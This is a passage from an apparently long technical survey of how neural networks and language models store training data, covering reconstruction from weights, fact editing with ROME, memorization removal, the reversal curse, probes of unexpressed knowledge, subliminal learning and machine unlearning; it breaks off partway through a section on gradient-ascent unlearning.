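In a classifier that outputs w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the example itself, so the trained weights are a weighted sum of training examples. If the examples are (2, 0) in class +1 and (0, 1) in class −1, the weights settle in the direction of (0.5, −1), which is 0.25 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 1). Adding (3, −1) to class +1 would leave this direction unchanged, because the classifier already gets that example right by a wide margin. Nobody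 can recover the two original examples from the direction, because the single example (0.4, −0.8) in class +1 would have produced the same one.

Larger networks give more equations, one for each weight. Haim and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 500 images, either handwritten digits or small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For the photographs, this gives about 4.1 million equations, and the unknowns are 1.5 million pixel values plus the multipliers. They started from 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted them until the sum came as close as possible to the actual weights. Dozens of the results were slightly noisy copies of training images.

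They made 100 such attempts and picked out the best results by comparing them with the real training images. Choosing one of 100,000 candidates adds about 17 bits of information, while an uncompressed photograph of this size takes 24,576, so the selection can't account for a detailed likeness. The images were recoverable from the weights, but someone without the originals would not have known which candidates to trust.

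The experiment also showed little local storage. Each unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel value, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. At most three or four of the 1,000 pictures resembled a training image. The other recovered images were present only as terms in a sum over all the weights, much like the patterns in the four-unit memory.

### How far reconstruction now reaches

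*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, to convolutional networks (a standard design for images) and to training sets of up to 5,000 images. With 500 training images, the method produced 101 good reconstructions from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class one, probably because more classes put more images on a margin.

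Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) worked with larger photographs in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. Their classifiers took as input an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a large published image model computes from a photograph. After training on 100 photographs, most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new ones. Oz and colleagues reconstructed the embeddings of the training photographs, then searched for images that would produce them. They also identified good reconstructions without the originals by looking for clusters of similar candidates. For one image model, CLIP, they used an image generator to turn the reconstructed embeddings into images. Some of these images matched only the kind of object in the original, and the generator supplied much of their detail.

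Researchers disagree about how reliable the reconstructions are. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Replacing two training images that activate the same units with a suitable blend, or splitting one image into two, leaves the sum unchanged. These alternatives can be arbitrarily far from the real images when the training set doesn't span the whole space of possible images. Haim and colleagues had avoided many false solutions by limiting pixel values to the correct range, and Refael and colleagues found that the attack got worse as they weakened this constraint.

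In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) argue, more optimistically, that an entire training set becomes recoverable once the number of weights is well above the number of examples times the number of values in each. With ten times as many weights as pixel values, they recovered all 100 photographs in a training set. The two results are compatible because Iurada and colleagues assume that all examples are vectors of the same known length. A blend of two different vectors of equal length is always shorter than either, so this assumption rules out merging and splitting. Even so, with ReLU units their method sometimes returned the negative of a training image, just as the four-unit memory can't distinguish p₁ from −p₁.

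Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, that training data can be approximately recovered with high probability from one simple type of network, in which only the last layer is trained, if the network is wide enough. They also showed that data with a simpler structure need less width.

Large language models are far below Iurada and colleagues' threshold. Llama 3 70B trained on more than 200 tokens for every weight, so there are many more unknowns than equations. This rules out recovering the whole corpus, as the capacity estimates do, but it doesn't rule out recovering particular texts. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes reconstruction from weights as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks.

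*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has a more modest goal for language models, which is to find a good substitute for the training data rather than recover it. Given a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, the method selects public documents that would have a similar training effect. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the target benchmark.

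Having a current AI model read the weights directly has not worked much better. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude identified the parts that copy earlier text in all 15 runs, but answered "English" every time it was asked about the training language. In the study that Kundu was repeating, GPT-6 Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar networks, so the failure may not be general. A correct answer would still identify only the language of the training data, not any specific text in it.

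### Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, with most of the layer's weights, then processes each token's activations separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward computation has almost the same form as a lookup in a memory. Leaving out biases, it is

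FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

The input x is the token's activations. Each key kᵢ is a column of one weight matrix, and each value vᵢ is a row of another. The function f determines how much each value contributes, based on how strongly its key matches x. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key responds to some pattern in the text so far, and that its value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely.

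Each pair of key and value vectors has its own weights, but this does not mean that a training item is stored in one place. A key may respond to several patterns, and the output sums the values of many keys. A sentence may therefore depend on many pairs, each of which is also used for other sentences.

Researchers still use this way of reading a network, which is now several years old. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activations into features, and reports that the original key–value pairs are nearly as interpretable. This result is about concepts people can recognize and doesn't show that a pair holds any particular document.

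*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent in an exact key–value form, with keys that come from the training data. Each training input adds one outer product to the layer's weights, made from the activations that entered the layer and the error at its output. Each training document therefore has its own terms in the sum, but the weights file holds only the total.

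### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method meant to change one fact at a time. ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix of one layer as a memory that maps a key for a subject to a value describing it.

To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor first runs the model on text that mentions the tower. The activations that enter the matrix at the last token of the tower's name are the key, k. The editor then searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the matrix outputs it. Finally, the editor changes the matrix W so that k produces v:

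W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u·k)

The added matrix is an outer product, or rank-one matrix. Multiplying W′ by k gives v for any vector u that isn't orthogonal to k, so the choice of u affects only other subjects.

For a small example, let the tower's key be (1, 0) and the Louvre's (0.6, 0.8), and let the value (1, 0) stand for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. A matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) gives Paris for both. Moving the tower to Rome requires changing its value by v − Wk = (−1, 1). If the editor sets u equal to the tower's key, k, the new rows are (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). This moves the tower to Rome, but the Louvre's value becomes (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Rome than to Paris. With u = (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to the Louvre's key, the new rows are (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). The tower is then in Rome and the Louvre is still in Paris, although all four weights have changed.

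Meng and colleagues chose u using statistics from a large sample of text, to limit its overlap with the keys of other subjects. An edit to GPT-2 XL, the full-sized GPT-2, changes a matrix of about ten million weights, but the edit can be specified with 8,000 numbers. The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the larger GPT-J. Edits usually carried over to rewordings of the fact and left answers about similar subjects unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning also taught GPT-J the new facts, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects.

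### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the fact

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name until the model stopped giving the correct answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers had the largest effect, and edits to those layers also worked best. They concluded that the model stores facts there.

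In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested fact by fact whether tracing results predicted which layer was best to edit, and found that they did not. Some layers were generally better to edit than others, but knowing where tracing had located a particular fact barely helped predict the best layer for that fact. Editing a layer could change a fact even when tracing had found no sign of the fact there.

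To change a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", an edit has to make "Rome" the most likely output. It can do this by adding a strong signal at any suitable layer, whether or not "Paris" came from that layer. A successful edit therefore shows that the model can hold a new association separately, but not that the editor found or erased the old one.

Researchers still use ROME, although the claim about location has not held up. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgements at the editing software's default layer, without causal tracing. The paper still describes ROME as identifying the layers and neurons responsible for recalling facts, so the older account persists even where researchers skip the step that supported it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of an edit helps identify the altered layer afterwards. An inserted fact can therefore be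 easier to locate than one the model learned in ordinary training, so edited facts are a poor guide to how trained ones are stored.

### Removing recitation in bulk

Another approach is to separate memorized text as a whole from general ability. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.

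A direction that serves only one memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text. If its curvature is 100 for one passage and zero for 9,999 others, the average is 0.01. A direction that helps a little everywhere, with a curvature of 1 for every passage, averages 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore split weight matrices in three layers of OLMo 2 7B into components, ranked the components by average curvature and deleted the lowest.

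Editing the model reduced the share of memorized web passages it completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, BalancedSubnet, switches off individual weights after training on a list of memorized passages. It reduced recitation to 6.0% for similar web passages, but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The curvature method doesn't need such a list to make the edit, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

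The edit also damaged other abilities, as these shares of the unedited model's scores show:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Predictions of ordinary text also got worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token.

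These side effects may occur because the model memorized its arithmetic, or because it calculates with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Low average curvature therefore marks weights that few inputs depend on, and those weights don't necessarily store memorized text. A simpler method, which ranked components by size instead of curvature, suppressed recitation about as well in the 7B model. This weakens the case that curvature is what distinguishes memorized text, though the curvature edit did better in a smaller language model and in an image classifier.

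In that image classifier, a tenth of the training labels were wrong. After the edit, it gave the memorized wrong label to 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. Here the memorized content was useless for anything else, so removing it did no visible harm.

Bernstein and colleagues separated noise images from real ones using Fisher information, which measures nearly the same thing as this average curvature. They found that the method separates wrong labels more cleanly when they calculate it from correctly labelled images only, but someone who doesn't already know which items are memorized can't make that selection. In a small transformer trained on regression problems, they removed memorized problems from a feed-forward layer and improved performance on new ones, but the same procedure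 on an attention layer only did harm.

### Memory in its own set of weights

Instead of separating memory from ability after training, a designer can give memory its own weights from the start. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, pair an ordinary language model with a second network that serves as its memory. They train the memory to imitate a search engine that finds similar contexts in the training text and reports which tokens came next. Both networks then process the same prompt, and the system mixes their predictions:

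P(next token) = (1 − α) × P(base model) + α × P(memory)

Adding a memory of 6.9 billion weights to a 410-million-weight model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of an ordinary model with 12 billion weights. Users can also swap separate memories built for biology, law and finance without changing the base model.

Setting α to zero removes the memory's contribution and leaves the base model unchanged. For a whole body of text, this meets the definition of local storage, provided the base model never trained on that text. The general memory doesn't meet this condition, because the base model had already trained on the same collection. The memory is also a transformer itself, and individual documents still share weights within it. An owner can remove the law memory cleanly, but removing one judgment from it is as hard as removing it from any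 other language model.

### Erasing one item and checking the others

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded in 1990 that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone showed that a network's items could be erased one at a time. ROME comes closest for facts in language models, because it changes one association and leaves neighbouring ones mostly intact. But replacing an answer doesn't establish that the old information is gone. The curvature edit suppresses memorized text in bulk, so it can't show that individual passages are separable.

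Bernstein and colleagues came closer to the required test with a small image classifier. They took one memorized image, calculated which directions in the weights most affected the network's output for that image, and removed up to nine of them. When the image was a real photograph with a wrong label, the network then gave its true label more often than the memorized one. The network still gave memorized labels to 99.8% of the wrongly labelled photographs as a whole, and its accuracy on real images hardly changed. When the image was pure noise, removing nine directions reduced accuracy on the noise images as a whole from 100% to 75.6%.

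So some memorized labels are close to functionally discrete, even though they share weights with thousands of others, while labels for noise images are much more entangled. The procedure requires the image itself, just as erasing a pattern from the four-unit memory requires the pattern. Bernstein and colleagues don't present it as a way to delete training data. Each label is also only about 3.3 bits, whereas a memorized passage of 50 tokens can involve more than a hundred bits spread over 50 predictions, many of which also depend on grammar and common phrases. The result is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could erase a single passage from a language model as cleanly.

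## What a model knows beyond the text it can recite

A model that can recite a text cannot always use the information in it. For example, it can complete a sentence about a person and still fail to answer a question about that person. A model can also sometimes use information that no document in its training data states.

### Biographies that models could recite but not use

Before measuring how many facts a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to test whether models can use what they memorize. They wrote six sentences about each of 100,000 people, giving details such as birth city and employer. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the models the same questions about the other half.

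When each person had one biography, the models memorized the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people correctly. They could learn nearly all the answers for the first half, so the question format was not the obstacle. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better.

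Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with the same model and training settings. When the wording varied but the sentence order did not, accuracy was 41%.

To find out why, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to identify a person's employer at several points in the biography. In models trained on single biographies, the probe succeeded only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it almost always succeeded. These models had apparently learned that a person with a certain birth date, university and field of study works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. A question that supplies only her name therefore doesn't give them enough information to identify her employer. In models trained on five varied biographies, the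 probe could read the employer as soon as the person's name had appeared. The single-biography models did much better on birth dates, at 33%, which supports this explanation because the birth date always came directly after the name.

Mixing questions into the training data also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this from the start for half the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A commercial model trains on all kinds of text, so it may be able to use a fact from a single web page. The experiment still shows that a model can recite a text perfectly without being able to use the facts in it.

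### "A is B" without "B is A"

Paraphrasing doesn't help if every version keeps the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be turned round. These are the shares of correct answers:

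| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the data. So training had no detectable effect on the reverse question, either in the answers the models gave or in the probabilities behind them.

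The training loss may explain this failure. A sentence of the form "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B. In the four-unit memory described earlier, either half of a pattern brings back the other because the weight from unit 1 to unit 4 equals the weight from unit 4 to unit 1. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failure to word order, and reports that models do understand inverse relations and that training on both orders largely removes the problem. The reverse statement doesn't always follow from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, and the test is fair only when it does.

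Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it to withhold information about private people. When the original fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

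Researchers have tried several remedies for the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed version. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a 1-billion-weight model and raised its success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

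Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such remedies change inside a model. Ordinary training still gave almost no correct reversals. Training a model to fill in hidden words raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45%, but accuracy fell to zero if the celebrity's name was never one of the hidden words. The model's activations for a fact and for its reverse also remained far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries in its weights.

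### How recent models do

The gap is much smaller for well-documented facts in recent commercial models, probably because their training data often gives such facts in both orders. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the article's text up to that point. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions about it, two in the article's order and two in reverse.

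GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could write out some reasoning first. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded if the questions followed the article's order and 74% if the order was reversed. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. Newer models now exist, so the exact figures may be out of date.

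Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. For these facts, unlike the ones Berglund and colleagues invented, the models must hold something that links the description to the name.

A model might pass the encoding test by guessing from the article, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. Another result suggests the test does measure storage. When models built for reasoning wrote out some reasoning, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode.

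Reasoning helps a model answer questions like where the band Oasis first performed, even though they need no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes. The extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But if the model makes up a related fact along the way, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

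### Correct answers that a model never gives

A different group led by Zorik Gekhman looked for correct answers that no amount of sampling brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how well different scores ranked the candidates:

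K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would generate the answer or the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a probe that used the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer was right.

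One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Matching each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own judgement ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The database's answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

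On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, with gaps from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

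### Did the probe learn the answers itself?

A probe is also a trained model, so it might have learned the facts during its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 questions and removed any that were also in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question. The probe therefore couldn't have learned from its training data who wrote a book in the test. They also used the same probe for every test question, the safeguard suggested earlier for decoders, so the facts about a particular book or bus had to come from the model being probed.

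The probe could still have learned a general cue. A preference for answers the model finds likely could not alone explain its success, since that would have pushed down answers the model never gave. A preference for tidy wording is a more serious possibility, because all the correct answers in the probe's training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. A probe with that preference would also favour a correct answer added from the same database.

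Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of the visible text predicted whether generated answers were correct at least as well as a probe did. They also asked a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "YES" every time and scored 50%, because half the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%. The output probabilities therefore already contained most of the apparently hidden knowledge.

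This second result doesn't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how a score ranks answers to the same question. Adding a constant to every score would leave K unchanged. *Inside-Out* is good evidence that models encode some answers they never give, but the size of the gap is less certain because the objection about style is still unresolved.

Other studies find that activations add little to predictions of whether an answer is right. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), using activations improved the AUC by 0.002 to 0.06 over information from the output. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations. A false answer based on a strong association can produce almost the same activations as a true one.

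A probe also needs someone to supply the candidate answer. Its success therefore shows that the model can help distinguish the right answer from others, but not that someone could recover the answer from the model.

### Facts that no training document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, though this was not stated in any document. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, so none was close enough to reveal the answer. Distances from three cities are usually enough to identify a point on the globe, but each document gave only one.

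After training on about 5,000 such statements per place, the models could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country, and describe what people eat there. They did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, Treutlein and colleagues asked the same questions about the other places, and the models gave those answers less often.

In other tests, models trained on single coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that produced them, such as dividing by three and rounding down, and could calculate its inverse. GPT-3.5 generally did worse when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. It is therefore more likely that training had already put the conclusion into the weights than that the fine-tuned models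 recalled a few examples and worked out the answer on the spot.

The method was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and it did worse than GPT-4 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Both models are now old, and the experiments don't establish how complex a fact newer models can infer. But they do show that a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data can't be sure that the model won't learn it. Deleting any one distance would also have made little difference, so the model depends on the collection and not on a particular document.

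### Preferences passed on through numbers

Training data can also change a model in ways that seem unrelated to what the data contains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded every output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was sometimes the cat.

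Nief and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common and cheap method, leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to each weight matrix:

new W = W + (α/r) × BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. (The ROME edit described earlier has rank one.) In the student model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

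The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before. An increase this large appeared only when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their conclusion is convincing for the open-weight models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the conclusion is less certain for those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, these students depended on their training data in a way that nobody could have discovered by reading it. But a favourite animal is a disposition rather than a fact, so this isn't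 a case of usable knowledge.

### Whether to call it knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies this definition to language models, treating a model's confidence in an answer as its degree of belief. The models became more confident when given good evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, which violates the rules of probability that a rational believer would follow. People often break these rules too, so breaking them doesn't show that models have no beliefs.

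The best case for saying that a model knows an answer it never gives is a comparison with people, which Gekhman and colleagues also make. If a woman can't recall her old teacher's name but recognizes it at once when she hears it, most people would say that she knew it all along.

But she does the recognizing herself, whereas in *Inside-Out* a classifier built by the researchers does it. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but we wouldn't say the tree knows its age. Similarly, the model may not use the information that a probe can read. Cummins, who denied that a chess program believes an instruction it merely executes, would presumably not call such information knowledge either.

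This objection is much weaker when the model picks the right answer from a list, as the models Calderon and colleagues tested did with reversed questions. The model itself uses the information to choose, without an outside classifier. It is reasonable to say that the model "knows" the answer in that case, as long as one adds that it can recognize the answer more reliably than produce it. When only a probe can find the answer, it is more accurate to say that the model "encodes information about the answer."

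City 50337 is a harder case. The model's answer is true, and the model can use it to answer questions about food and geography. Thousands of distance measurements support the answer, which is better evidence than a single web page. This could count as knowledge if a reliable process is enough for justification, but perhaps not if a knower must be able to give reasons, because the model may be unable to cite the distances.

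### What to specify when saying that a model knows something

People can describe the results accurately without settling this dispute, but "GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is" leaves out too much. A useful description includes the form of the question, because a model may complete a sentence or choose from a list correctly but fail when the question is reversed. It also includes the prompt, the number of tries, whether the model could reason before answering, and whether the researchers used a probe.

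Finally, the statement should include how consistent the answers were. A model that correctly answers three of the four questions Calderon and colleagues ask about a fact has usable knowledge for many purposes, but by their definition it doesn't know the fact. Reporting "three of four, without reasoning, failing one reversed question" avoids having to classify the fact as known or unknown.

The same details matter when a model fails to answer, because it might produce the information if the question were ordered differently or if it wrote a few sentences of reasoning first.

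## Whether unlearning removes information from the weights

A model can encode an answer it never gives, so suppressing an answer does not necessarily remove anything from the weights. Developers use methods called unlearning to try to make models forget things, for example because a person wants her data erased, a publisher objects to the use of a book, or a text contains information that helps people build weapons. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object that the term now covers refusals, output filters and edited facts. They would reserve it for attempts to match a model trained without a precisely specified set of data.

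### What removal would mean

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove a web page containing her telephone number from its language model. To end local storage of the page, the company would have to cut out the part of the weights that holds it, and nobody has shown how to do this for one document in an ordinary language model. To end recoverability, it would have to make the page's text no easier to extract than from a model that wasn't trained on the page. To end dependence, it would need a model no different from one trained without the page. To end usable knowledge, it would have to ensure that no prompt can produce her number.

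Retraining from scratch without the page ends dependence on it, including the effects on later learning that subtracting the page's own updates would leave in place. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define success by comparison with retraining. If D is the training data and F is the part to remove, called the forget set, then

Unlearn(Train(D), F) must have the same distribution as Train(D without F)

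The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data can end with different weights. It is stricter than differential privacy, which only keeps each item's influence small. Yoon and colleagues also accept approximate unlearning, in which the two distributions only have to be close.

### What retraining leaves behind

A retrained model can still fail on recoverability if the data holds near-copies of the deleted text, as in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment. It can also fail on usable knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. The model has still learned from the records of similar people, so a user who supplies that person's address and a few other details may get a correct guess about her health. A model retrained without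 any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw him, perhaps because the data includes pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might prevent that, but it would remove far more than Spiderman.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the same difficulty with single facts, warning that a model may be able to work out a removed fact from related ones. For example, a model that no longer holds the fact that Tom is Ann's uncle can infer it if it still holds the facts that Tom is Bill's brother and Bill is Ann's father.

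A lower score on questions about the forgotten data is therefore not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model might still answer some of them, so a model that refuses them all may be further from the standard. Unlearning can also remove too little. For example, a model trained on unauthorized solutions to mathematics problems might stop reciting them but keep the skill it gained from them.

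### Retraining only what the data touched

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. Each answer comes from a vote among the models. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the item. The developer also splits each shard into slices, introduces them one at a time during training, and saves a copy of the weights before each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the item appeared.

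Training a separate model on each shard of the data keeps that shard's information in one model's weights by design. Items within a shard still share weights, so the developer has to retrain that model to remove an item and can't just delete it from the weights.

With the data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight deletion requests on a simple task was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With 39 requests on ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from pretrained networks greatly reduced that loss. Eight requests spread at random affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average, while 39 affect about 17, so nearly every model needs retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which lowers accuracy more on a hard task.

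A developer has to plan for such methods before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply them to an existing model like Llama 3 405B, and that they are very expensive for models of that size.

Another approach is to replay the training run. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, further trained existing models while recording the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes. To delete some examples, the system goes back to a copy of the weights from before the model saw them and repeats the rest of the run, replacing them with blanks that contribute nothing. When the system deleted a random 5% of the examples, all 2,775,208,960 numbers in a replayed Pythia model exactly matched those of a separate reference run. In a smaller model, closing up the gaps instead of leaving blanks produced different weights. "The model trained without this page" therefore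 doesn't identify a single set of weights unless one also specifies how training would have gone.

Replay can require repeating most of the training run. If one deleted example sits at a random point in training, the developer has to repeat half the run on average. With 99 such examples, the earliest comes about 1% of the way through on average, so the developer has to repeat about 99%.

### Changing the weights after training

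Most unlearning methods for language models skip retraining and adjust the finished weights. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, so that each weight moves in the direction that makes the unwanted text less probable:

new w = old w + η × (∂loss/∂w)

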